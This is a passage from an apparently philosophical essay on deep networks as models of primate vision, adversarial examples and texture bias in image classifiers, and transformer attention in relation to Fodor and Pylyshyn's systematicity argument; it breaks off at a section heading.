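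Comparing the network with a second monkey also makes its score look better. Cao and Yamins put the network's correlation with IT at about 0.7 and, from unpublished data, the correlation between two monkeys at about 0.8. They conclude that the network captures about 87% of the variance it could be expected to capture. But dividing 0.7 by 0.8 gives a correlation of about 0.88, and squaring that to get the share of variance gives only about 77%. They acknowledge that the remaining gap matters and that closing it may require feedback connections, which these networks lack.

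A more serious difficulty is that Kaplan and Craver's second condition is about causes, while a regression compares only activity. The order of the layers matches the order of the areas, which is some evidence of a shared organisation. A direct test would disturb V4 and the network's third layer in equivalent ways and check whether IT and the top layer change alike. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* points out that defenders of these models need not claim a complete explanation, only that some of a model's structure accurately represents the brain's.

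### Why a hard task might leave few solutions

Cao and Yamins's other argument is about why the visual system is as it is. Nobody trained the 2014 network to resemble V4, yet its third layer did. A natural explanation is that any system of this general kind needs a middle stage like V4 to recognise objects. This would also explain the monkey's V4, as biologists explain fins by the demands of swimming.

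The explanation works only if the task has few solutions. Cao and Yamins therefore propose the contravariance principle: the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has. They count task A as harder than task B if everything that solves A also solves B. They admit that this makes the principle a tautology, but think it has a surprising consequence for research. Scientists usually begin with a simplified task, but it would be better to begin with the difficult, realistic one. A network that only has to tell two shapes apart on a grey background could do so in many ways, most of them unlike the brain's.

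The principle bears on multiple realisability, the idea that very different mechanisms can have the same mental capacity. Philosophers have often used this idea to argue that psychology can't be reduced to neuroscience. A second network for exclusive-or shows how different two mechanisms can be:

g₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
g₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
y = g₁ + g₂

It gives the same answers as the earlier network and has the same number of units. But the earlier network's hidden layer puts the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) at the same point, while this one separates them and puts (0, 0) and (1, 1) together. Over the four inputs, a regression from g₁ and g₂ explains none of the variation in h₁. If a monkey used one solution and a network the other, their behaviour would match perfectly, but the score for that neuron would be zero.

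Cao and Yamins would expect this, because exclusive-or is easy. They conjecture that recognising objects in natural scenes is hard enough to rule out most alternatives. If they are right, multiple realisability still holds as a claim about materials, since the same organisation can exist in both cells and computer chips, but it becomes less plausible as a claim about the steps by which a system recognises objects.

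In support of the bet, they argue that it would be a remarkable coincidence if networks trained only on labelled images predicted the activity of monkey neurons without sharing something important with them, especially since so many other models did worse. They allow that evolution may sometimes have hit on one of several possible solutions by accident, in which case there is no reason to expect a network to find the same one. The principle also has a problem that the definition of difficulty can't solve. A harder task has fewer solutions, but those may still be very unlike each other.

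### The demand for controlled experiments

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* that the good predictions have misled people. Their main target is Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by how well they predict neural and behavioural data. Each model's score is an average over many images that differ in many ways at once, so nobody can tell which image features produced it. Bowers and colleagues want controlled experiments instead, in which researchers change one feature and check whether people and networks react alike.

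Dujmović and colleagues created a real case like the fruit example. They added small patches of pixels to photographs so that the position of the patch indicated the category, and a network learned to rely on the patches. They then measured how differently the network responded to each pair of images, did the same for neurons in monkey IT, and correlated the two sets of differences. With some arrangements of the patches, this network matched IT as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs.

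The experimenters had to arrange the patches so that the distances between them mirrored the monkeys' responses to get that result. The experiment therefore shows that a high score can come from an irrelevant feature, but not that ordinary networks get their scores this way. Bowers and colleagues add that, in unpublished work on regression scores, the patches improved the fit however they were arranged, which would be more worrying.

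The rankings also rested on little data. In 2023, Brain-Score's figures for IT came from three monkeys and two very similar sets of images. One network ranked in the top ten on one set of V1 data and outside the top 110 on another.

An experiment on the relations between parts provides a better argument against the networks. People learned to identify simple figures and then saw altered versions. They rarely accepted a figure as the same if a part had moved from above another to below it, but often did if the relations were unchanged, even though more pixels differed. Networks accepted both versions, even after training on such relations. An average over photographs would probably hide this failure, because few photographs differ only in how an object's parts are arranged. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) discusses this experiment again and criticizes peer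 review for rewarding studies that find similarities between networks and people.

Bowers and colleagues also doubt that evolution optimised vision for classifying images. Animals use vision for much else, and evolution modifies what it already has under pressures that change over time. The human spine, for example, is poorly suited to walking upright because it evolved from the spine of four-legged animals. If vision has a similar history, training a network on one task from scratch may produce a very different visual system.

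In their reply, *Let's move forward*, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) describe plans to add new comparisons with humans to Brain-Score. They also complain that Bowers and colleagues reject the leading models without producing alternatives and would split the study of vision into a separate model for each phenomenon. Bowers and colleagues had in fact pointed to older psychological models that build objects out of simple parts, which explain some of the experiments. But those models can't process photographs, an ability DiCarlo and colleagues regard as a prerequisite for a scientific understanding of vision. So the two sides disagree about what a model of vision must do before it is worth testing. It seems wrong to ignore a model that explains how people treat the parts of an object just because it can't take pixels as input, but such a model also leaves out the untangling that makes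 recognition hard.

Wichmann and colleagues (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, accept that current networks fail many psychological tests but expect progress, because networks have already overcome some earlier failures. By contrast, *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) argues that the mismatch with human vision is getting worse as networks become larger and more accurate.

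### More accurate networks, and larger ones

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that better engineering had stopped automatically producing better models of the brain, a trend that in 2014 had seemed likely to continue. They compared fit to IT with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Among the best-fitting models, the fit improved until accuracy reached about 70%, where the models explained about half the variance, and then declined. They also compared hundreds of networks from a public library. EVA-02, a 2023 network that beats humans on ImageNet, fitted IT no better than a network from 2019.

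Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained over 600 networks themselves under controlled conditions, and found a plateau instead of a decline. If C is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations, their curves for fit to neurons and fit to behaviour are

neural fit = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)
behavioural fit = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)

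where 1 is the highest possible score. The neural fit can never pass 0.48 on this curve, however large C becomes. The behavioural fit, which measures whether networks and primates confuse the same objects, approaches a perfect score. It does so very slowly, though: halving the remaining gap takes about 100,000 times as much computation.

The two studies' results may differ because Gokce and Schrimpf trained their networks on similar data by similar methods, whereas the networks in the public library were built over a decade as practice changed. If so, size alone produces the plateau, and something else about recent networks produces the decline. Linsley and colleagues looked for a design choice that explained the differences among the more accurate networks but didn't find one.

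The contravariance principle implies that harder tasks should bring networks closer to the brain, but only while the brain's own solution is among those that can do the task. The decline at higher accuracy is therefore compatible with the principle. Once a task requires more than a monkey's visual system can do, or rewards the use of clues that monkeys don't use, making it harder rules out the brain's solution. Cao and Yamins had said that the task should be one the animal actually faces. Sorting internet photographs into 1,000 categories may have been a good substitute only up to a certain level of accuracy.

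Changing what networks learn can still improve the fit. Linsley and colleagues had people mark the parts of images that mattered for recognising objects, then trained networks to rely on the same parts. These networks predicted IT responses better. Gokce and Schrimpf found that adding training data improved the fit more than making networks larger. The type of data also mattered, and training on handwritten digits barely helped. Architecture made a large difference when data were scarce, but with enough data convolutional networks and transformers reached a similar fit.

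### Networks that have learned nothing

Some convolutional networks resemble the visual cortex in their activity before any training. In *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain* (2020), Truzzi and Cusack reported that architecture contributed more than learned weights to the similarity with IT. In *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* (2025), Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner tested very wide networks with random weights on recordings from monkeys and humans. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, some of the convolutional ones came close to classic trained networks in how well they matched the recordings. These networks used pooling to shrink the grid of positions and had many more filters in later layers.

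An untrained network can predict neural responses partly because a random filter still responds to some local patterns more than to others, and pooling its responses gives some tolerance for position. Thousands of such filters provide many features for the regression, and fitting it to the neural data picks out the useful ones. This fitting partly substitutes for training the network. Bowers and colleagues had already cited a finding by Elmoznino and Bonner that networks whose activations vary along more independent dimensions predict neurons better, whatever their architecture or training. A very wide random network may benefit from the same effect. But width can't be the whole explanation, since Kazemian and colleagues found that it helped other architectures much less.

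Other results suggest that random networks predict activity best in the early visual areas. *Neural responses in early, but not late, visual cortex are well predicted* reports that sufficiently complex convolutional networks with random weights predict activity well in those areas, but not in later ones. Leutengger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Match Backpropagation at V1*, compared four learning rules in identical convolutional networks, using brain scans of three people who had viewed 720 images. An untrained network matched V1 activity as well as one trained by backpropagation. This makes sense if matching V1 mostly requires local filters, which the architecture provides without training.

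Training also seems to make the order of the layers correspond to the order of the brain areas. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared networks that had the same architecture but were trained on different tasks. For most tasks, V4 matched a later layer than V1 did. In the untrained network, and in networks trained on a few tasks such as finding edges, both areas matched the same layer. An untrained network can therefore score well on regression but lack the organisation that Cao and Yamins need for their mapping.

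Even where random networks fit the brain well, the task may still be part of the explanation. The thousands of small networks in the 2014 study had random filters, but the more accurate ones fitted IT better. In that experiment, the demands of recognition shaped the architecture but not the individual weights. Evolution could have done something similar, selecting wiring that made objects easier to recognise and left less for each animal to learn. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* reports random networks that fit the brain better than trained classifiers, but the researchers selected the architectures for that fit, so the result doesn't show whether selecting for recognition alone would have led to the same designs.

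## Images that fool classifiers, and the features a network uses

Networks whose activations predict the firing of monkey neurons fairly well can still make mistakes that look absurd to people. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues reported that a change too small to see could make a classifier mislabel a photograph. Researchers call such images adversarial examples. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), a network labelled a slightly altered photograph of a panda "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Each pixel value had changed by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. Stickers on a real stop sign can similarly make a network classify it as a yield sign, as Buckner (2020) describes in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*.

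These mistakes threaten Buckner's earlier argument that convolutional networks form general ideas. If a change nobody can see makes a network classify a picture of a panda as a gibbon, the network may have sorted the animals by something other than what makes them pandas or gibbons.

### How tiny changes add up

Early explanations blamed the non-linearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the networks were too linear. A linear classifier's score is simply a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose an attacker moves every input by a small amount ε, upwards if its weight is positive and downwards if its weight is negative. Every one of the n inputs then raises the score, and if the weights have an average size of m, the total change is

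ε × m × n.

A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 inputs, each on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for full brightness. If the weights average 0.01 in size and every input moves by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 0.01 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 15. That is enough to take it from −5 to 10. If the function σ turns the score into a probability, changing each input by 1% of its range can therefore raise the probability of "gibbon" from less than 1% to more than 99.99%.

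Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because its contributions mostly cancel. If all the weights are 0.01 in size, the typical change is 0.01 × 0.01 × √150,528, or about 0.04, which is nearly 400 times smaller.

A deep network isn't linear, but one built from ReLU units is linear in pieces, and Goodfellow and colleagues guessed that this would be close enough. They used backpropagation to find the slope of the loss for each pixel instead of each weight, and moved every pixel by ε in the direction that increased the loss:

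x′ = x + ε × sign(slope of the loss at x)

With this single step and a much larger ε of 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People could still read the digits easily.

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that accurate classifiers are "not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label". They compared the networks to a Potemkin village, convincing only from the usual viewpoint. The arithmetic shows that a great many weak signals can outweigh a few strong ones, but this doesn't establish their conclusion, because the weak signals might still carry real information about pandas.

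### A cat with an elephant's skin

Networks might use texture more than people do. Fur and skin look much the same all over an animal, so a network could recognise them from small patches without working out the animal's outline. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with images in which shape and texture indicated different categories. They started with 160 pictures of objects from 16 categories and 48 pictures of textures, all of which four standard networks classified correctly. They combined the objects' shapes with the textures using the method Gatys and colleagues had used to repaint photographs in the style of Van Gogh. One of the 1,280 resulting images had the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant.

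People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The convolutional network ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks between 17.2% and 42.9%.

The cause seemed to lie more in the training images than in the architecture. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, with no information about how they fitted together, still had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues therefore repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. After training on these images, the patch-based network reached a top-five accuracy of only 10% on them, while ResNet-50 reached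 79%. On images whose shape and texture indicated different categories, ResNet-50 now chose the shape 81% of the time.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute that the original networks preferred texture at all. They point out that the "clock texture" on an aeroplane contained pieces of clock outlines as well as colours, and that it also covered the background. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

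Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. They hid the overall shape by cutting each picture into nine squares and shuffling them, and hid local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel, by doing the same with 36 squares. They smoothed away texture with a filter that kept most edges. Twenty people took the same test, this time choosing from written names. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of what each scored on the intact pictures.

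| | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP, a vision transformer trained with captions | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

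The ResNet-50 with basic training performed far worse after the fine shuffling than after the smoothing, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relied mainly on local shape. But some of the difference may reflect how much each method removed. By their own measurements, the smoothing left about half of the texture, whereas shuffling 36 squares left less than a fifth of the shape.

The two studies also measure different things. A network can depend heavily on local shape in ordinary photographs and still classify by texture when shape and texture conflict. Both studies found that the standard network differed from people and that different training made it more like them.

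Vision transformers divide an image into patches and process each patch using information from all the others. Earlier studies found that they relied less on texture than convolutional networks did. In the table, however, ViT does only about as well as the ResNet-50 with modern training, despite having more than three times as many weights. Neither its design nor its size gave it a clear advantage. CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions, came closest to people on all four tests. It was the same size as ViT, which suggests that the training made the difference.

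The features a network relies on also vary with the kind of image it classifies. In the same study, networks that classified satellite and aerial images relied much more on texture, which makes sense for fields and housing estates, and networks that classified medical images relied more on colour.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that classifiers also use patterns that, unlike textures, people can't see, and that adversarial changes work by altering these patterns.

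Let y be 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let f(x) measure some feature of the image x. Ilyas and colleagues call the feature useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, meaning the feature tends to be high for cats and low for dogs. They call it robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted small change to every image.

Suppose the average for ear shape is 0.8 and an attacker can lower it by at most 0.1. The average stays positive, so ear shape is robust. A faint pattern spread over the whole picture might have an average of 0.5, but the attacker might lower it by 2, because small changes to thousands of pixels add up. The average is then −1.5, and the pattern points to the wrong animal. Ordinary training uses both features, because both help predict the label.

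To test whether such patterns exist, the researchers took a trained network and altered each picture in its training set until the network put it in a different category. They then labeled the picture with that category, so a picture that everyone would call a dog might now carry the label "cat". They trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

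In one version they chose the new category at random. In the other, every category had a fixed replacement, so all the dogs, for example, were relabeled "cats". The second version is the harder test, because a network that learned from the visible animals would call every real dog a cat and get almost nothing right.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
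| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 contains tiny photographs in ten categories, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The new networks were trained only on pictures whose labels looked wrong to people, yet they classified many ordinary photographs correctly. The invisible changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of the labeled category. This also explains why the same altered image often fools several networks, since networks trained on similar photographs are likely to learn the same patterns.

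Eric Wallace objected that the first network had learned from correct labels, and that the altered pictures merely transferred what it had learned to the second. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this description but replied that the pictures could transfer only what the first network had learned about the faint patterns. The reply seems right, because what the second network learned worked on unaltered photographs.

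Some adversarial images work differently. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% and 33.4%. They then made images that fooled one network but not others of the same design that had started from different random weights. Networks trained on these images scored only 11.3% and 7.8%, about what guessing would give. The fooled network usually went back to the correct label after small random changes to the images, such as flips, crops and rotations. Crawford and colleagues call such images bugs because they exploit blind spots in one network. Bugs were common when the attacker could change the pictures only very slightly. When each pixel value could change by up to 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, nearly all successful attacks instead used patterns that the other networks had learned too.

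### How easy networks are to fool now

The main defence is adversarial training. At each training step, researchers alter the images to fool the network, then train it to give the altered images their correct labels. Crawford and colleagues compared two ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, using an attack that takes 100 small steps and has full access to the network's weights.

| Largest change to a pixel value | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
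|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 87.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 83.2% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 61.6% |
| 16/255 | 0.7% | 14.2% |

Ordinary training still gives almost no protection. Adversarial training helps a great deal, but it reduces accuracy somewhat on normal photographs and fails against moderately larger changes. These figures come from testing a fairly small network against an attacker who knows everything about it, so they don't show how often larger systems fail in everyday use.

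Ilyas and colleagues hoped to get similar protection by changing the data. They used an adversarially trained network to construct pictures that contained mainly robust features, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the new network kept 42.2% accuracy at a perturbation size of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255. It had apparently learned new fragile patterns from the supposedly robust pictures.

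### Emeralds and faint patterns

If the faint patterns do predict the category, it is hard to say what is wrong with using them. Buckner connects this problem to Nelson Goodman's new riddle of induction. Call something "grue" if it is green before some future time t or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second leads us to expect blue emeralds after t. Goodman called predicates like "green" projectible because we can extend them from past cases to new ones, and the riddle is to explain what makes a predicate projectible.

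Both "grue" and "green" can be defined by mentioning a time, so that can't be what makes "grue" suspicious. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue before t, green after it) would define "green" as "grue before t and bleen afterwards". Goodman concluded that we favour "green" only because we have always used it. Quine gave the more reassuring answer that evolution shaped us to notice similarities that helped our ancestors survive, so we have some reason to trust them.

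A classifier's training photographs also fit more than one rule. One rule identifies cats by the shape of their ears, and another by a faint pattern in their pictures. People would never think of the second rule, because evolution didn't equip them to see the pattern. But Quine's answer doesn't show that only the features people notice are projectible, and he expected mature sciences to stop relying on our natural sense of similarity. The pattern also holds in photographs the network has never seen, which is a test "grue" has not passed. Those photographs come from the same collection as the training set, though, so the test doesn't show how far the pattern can be projected beyond that collection.

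### Patterns made by the instrument

Buckner proposes that some of the faint patterns may be artefacts, which are systematic patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. Researchers had tended to treat the faint patterns either as noise or as real properties of the pictured objects. Buckner's examples of artefacts include the Doppler effect. Suppose a train travelling at 30 metres per second sounds a horn at 400 hertz. Someone beside the track hears about 439 hertz as the train approaches and 368 as it moves away. A naive listener would conclude that the horn had changed its note, but someone who understands the effect can use the two frequencies to work out the train's speed. Weather forecasters use Doppler shifts in a similar way.

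An artefact can therefore be a reliable guide to one thing and misleading about another. When engineers add smooth waves together to build a signal that has a sudden jump, the sum always overshoots at the jump. In a heartbeat recording, the overshoot could help locate parts of the beat, but using its height to set a pacemaker's voltage could be a serious mistake.

Buckner also gives an example from his own life. While he lived in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest gave him migraine auras, in which a jagged shape spreads across the field of vision. He had them nowhere else in the country, so an aura perfectly predicted that he was in that forest. But nothing in the forest was jagged, and a pill that stopped the auras would not have changed the trees.

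This suggests testing whether a feature is real by intervening on it, which should change other things if it is. The test suits sciences that can manipulate what they study, but it is little help with photographs. Editing a picture of a cat doesn't change the cat, whether the edit removes the faint pattern or the ears, so the test doesn't distinguish between those two features.

Another of Buckner's tests is triangulation, which he takes from sociology. If very different methods all find the same feature, it is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They made one set of pictures containing only robust features and another containing only fragile ones, trained networks on each by several methods, and compared the results with what the same methods achieved on normal pictures. On a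 set of small ImageNet photographs, networks trained with labels reached 88% of their normal accuracy from the robust features and 64.5% from the fragile ones. The figures were 77.5% and 7.4% for networks that learned without labels by comparing altered copies of the same picture, and 86.1% and 14.1% for networks that learned to remove noise from pictures.

Li and colleagues conclude that the fragile features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning. That fits Buckner's idea of an artefact, but another explanation is possible. Training without labels does not specifically favour preserving a faint pattern that is useful only for predicting the label, so the network may miss the pattern even if it is present in photographs of cats. Buckner points out that birds with four types of colour receptor see contrasts in plumage that most humans can't, and we don't call those contrasts unreal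 just because our eyes miss them.

### Whether the network has the concept

Suppose an attacker adds the faint cat pattern to a picture of a dog, and the network outputs "cat". On a teleosemantic view, this output is a mistake, because training selected it for matching pictures that people had labelled "cat". But the hidden units that detect the pattern respond correctly, because the pattern is there. The error occurs in the step from the pattern to the animal, as when a shopkeeper who checks only the watermark on banknotes accepts a forgery that has a good watermark.

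On this account, adversarial images show that the network's category of cats has different boundaries from ours. They don't show that it has learned nothing about cats, as the comparison with a Potemkin village implies. This is compatible with Buckner's definition of abstraction, which is relative to a range of variation. A network can tolerate changes of position and angle that alter thousands of pixels a lot, but not a change that alters each of them a little. It is harder to say that such a network has the ordinary concept of a cat, because under that concept a dog can't become a cat through changes nobody can see.

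Some experiments suggest that people and networks are more alike than adversarial images make them seem. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess which label a machine had given to an adversarial image. In eight experiments on five sets of images, people picked the machine's label over the alternatives more often than chance, even for images that others had described as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". Zhou and Firestone suggest that networks judge what things look like much as people do, but can't distinguish what a thing looks like from what it is, as a person does when they see that a cloud looks like a dog without believing it is one.

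*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes the evidence, reporting that agreement was weak and varied greatly across people and images. It reports that people seemed to be making educated guesses from superficial clues such as colour, helped by the short list of possible answers. When the experimenters controlled for such factors, agreement fell almost to chance. Even the original result concerned what people expected a machine to answer, not what they saw themselves. It is also little help with the panda, because people see no difference between the two pictures and so have no basis for guessing "gibbon".

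The difference between looking like something and being it still affects what a classifier can learn. People learn that a toy cat is not a cat by picking it up or waiting for it to move. A network trained only on pictures and labels cannot do either, so the "cat" label is its only evidence of what a cat is.

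## Attention, and a transformer that keeps track of variables

A convolutional network applies the same filters to every picture. This works well for edges, which look much the same wherever they occur. Words are harder because a word's contribution to a sentence depends on the words around it. In "Ann thanked Bob because he had helped her", "he" refers to Bob and "her" to Ann, but in another sentence these pronouns could refer to other people. Transformers, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, recalculate for each text how much every word should draw on the others.

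This bears on Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection to the networks of the 1980s. To represent that Ann loves Bob, a system has to connect Ann with one role and Bob with the other, and be able to swap them. Researchers call this binding. They have watched a small transformer learn a version of it and traced how that version works.

### How attention works

A transformer first turns each token into a vector. Each layer then updates every token's vector in two steps. The attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a small network with one hidden layer then processes each vector separately. Both steps add their result to the vector instead of replacing it, so each token has a running vector, called the residual stream, that builds up from layer to layer. After the last layer, a language model uses the final token's vector to calculate a probability for every possible next token.

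For the attention step, the network multiplies each token's vector by three trained tables of weights. This gives the token three new vectors, called its query, key and value. The query of one token and the key of another determine how much the first draws on the second, and the value is the information that the second passes on. If q is a token's query, and kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of token i, then

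aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d)
output = Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ

The product q·kᵢ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, so it is large when the two vectors point the same way. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, stops the scores from growing too large when d is large. The rest of the first line is the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive attention weights that add up to 1.

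Suppose a text has two tokens, each represented by a vector with two entries, and the trained weights make a token's query and value equal to its vector and its key equal to twice its vector. The last token's vector is (1, 0), so its query is (1, 0) and its key is (2, 0). The earlier token's vector is (0, 1), so its key is (0, 2). The last token's query has a score of 2 with its own key and 0 with the earlier token's. Dividing by √2 gives 1.41 and 0. Since exp(1.41) is about 4.11 and exp(0) is 1, the attention weights are 4.11/5.11 and 1/5.11, or 0.80 and 0.20.

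The second row of the table shows what happens if the earlier token's vector is (2, 0) instead.

| Earlier token's vector | Its key | Weight on earlier token | Weight on last token | Output | Last token's new vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, 2) | 0.20 | 0.80 | (0.80, 0.20) | (1.80, 0.20) |
| (2, 0) | (4, 0) | 0.80 | 0.20 | (1.80, 0) | (2.80, 0) |

The last token and all the trained weights are the same in both rows. Changing only the context reversed the proportions of the mixture.

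Each layer has several attention heads, which are separate sets of query, key and value weights that work in parallel. One head might connect pronouns with nouns while another connects verbs with their subjects. The attention formula ignores word order, so transformers also need information about each token's position. In most language models, each token can receive information only from itself and earlier tokens, which matters for several of the results below.

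### Weights computed from the prompt

In the exclusive-or network, the connection from h₂ to the output has the weight −2 for every input. But in the attention example, the number that multiplies the earlier token's value is 0.20 in one context and 0.80 in the other. Giunti and Garavaglia (2026), in *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1*, describe this as a system in which the outputs of some networks become the weights of others. A transformer computes its scores by multiplying a query by each key, just as an ordinary layer multiplies its input by its weights. Attention therefore amounts to a small network with one hidden unit for each token in the prompt. The keys are the weights leading into the hidden units, and the values are the weights leading out. Training fixes how the transformer computes these weights from the prompt, so the weights can differ from one prompt to another.

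Giunti and Garavaglia also count them. A prompt of n tokens produces

D(n) = N × [h(dₖ + dᵥ) + 2dₘ] × n

such weights, where N is the number of layers, h the number of heads in each layer, dₖ and dᵥ the lengths of the keys and values, and dₘ the length of the running vector. In GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, this comes to about 4.7 million per token. A 200-token prompt produces 944 million, about 0.5% of the number of trained weights, and the longest prompt GPT-3 accepted, 2,048 tokens, produces 5.5%. The two numbers would be equal at about 37,000 tokens.

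Half of this count comes from the term 2dₘ, which covers the results that each layer adds to the running vector. Calling these "weights" seems arbitrary, because when a network adds two vectors, either could be called the weight and the other the input. Leaving them out halves the count for GPT-3, but the count still grows in proportion to prompt length. Giunti and Garavaglia caution that the count doesn't measure how much the prompt-dependent weights contribute to the result.

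They also acknowledge that the idea is older than the transformer. A hypernetwork is a network that generates the weights of another. In a fast-weight system, some weights change quickly in response to the current input, while others change only in training. In 2021 Schlag and colleagues showed that a simplified form of attention, without softmax, is a fast-weight system. It adds up the products of values and keys in a single table,

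W = Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ,

and multiplies the table by the query to get the output. Suppose a text pairs Ann with pie and Bob with jam, and the keys for Ann and Bob are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A query of (1, 0) then returns the value for pie. If Bob's key were (0.6, 0.8), the same query would return pie plus 0.6 of jam, because the two keys overlap.

In this example, the system takes the association between Ann and pie from the text and uses it immediately, although no trained weight connects the two. Language models can do something similar on a larger scale. Given a few examples of a new task in the prompt, a model can often do the task without any change to its trained weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Giunti and Garavaglia suggest that this depends at least partly on the model constructing weights suited to the problem. The example shows how that could happen, but we would have to look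 inside a particular model to find out whether it does this.

Newer kinds of attention change how many weights a prompt produces. In Schlag and colleagues' simplified form, the table W stays the same size however long the text is, so the number of weights doesn't grow. Many current models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share their keys and values. If GPT-3 had 8 sets of keys and values in each layer instead of 96, it would produce a twelfth as many weights, but the number would still grow linearly with the length of the prompt. Some of GPT-3's layers can draw on only certain earlier tokens, but this doesn't affect the count, because every token still gets a key and a value. In all these designs, the prompt supplies weights for later steps, so Giunti and Garavaglia's *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations* (2026) defines the relation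 without relying on softmax or any other detail of the standard transformer.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection was about systematicity, the link between being able to think that Ann loves Bob and being able to think that Bob loves Ann. Classical theories of the mind explain this link by supposing that thoughts have parts, as sentences do. The same symbols for Ann, Bob and loving occur in both thoughts, and the rules that operate on them depend only on how they are arranged. The language of thought, which Lopes wanted to combine with convolutional networks, is a system of such symbols.

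In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn posed a dilemma for anyone who preferred neural networks as models of the mind. Either the networks fail to capture systematicity, or they capture it only by implementing a classical symbol system. In the second case, the network would only describe the mind's hardware, and the explanation of how we think would still be classical. They also thought that an example of a systematic network would not be enough. If one can train a network to represent that Ann loves Bob without it being able to represent that Bob loves Ann, then being a network doesn't explain why people who can think one of these thoughts can also think the other.

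Researchers have tested the first horn by leaving certain combinations out of the training data. According to Millière and Buckner, standard transformers are nearly perfect at using a known word in a familiar kind of sentence where they haven't seen it before. They fail almost completely at building kinds of sentence missing from training, such as ones with more deeply nested phrases. Researchers later traced some of these failures to quirks in how the tests represented sentence meanings, and transformers did much better without those quirks.

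In 2023, Lake and Baroni tried a different kind of training, giving a transformer a long series of small invented languages, each with its own vocabulary and a few examples. If "dax" means a red dot and "fep" means "three times", then "dax fep" means three red dots. The network had to learn to work out each new language from its examples, which is a form of in-context learning. On new languages it matched people's accuracy and made some of the same mistakes. Critics, including Woydt and colleagues (2025), replied that the network failed on trivial variations of structures it had learned. Its performance depended on which label went with which meaning, and it couldn't handle more repetitions than appeared in its training.

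A classical system that could interpret "three times" would also be able to interpret "four times". People are less reliable than an ideal classical system, and Millière and Buckner observe that the dispute depends partly on which of the two the network is supposed to match. But a score can't show how a network produces its answers. The network can score well by using shortcuts, or badly because something interferes with a procedure it has learned.

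### Learning to follow a chain of assignments

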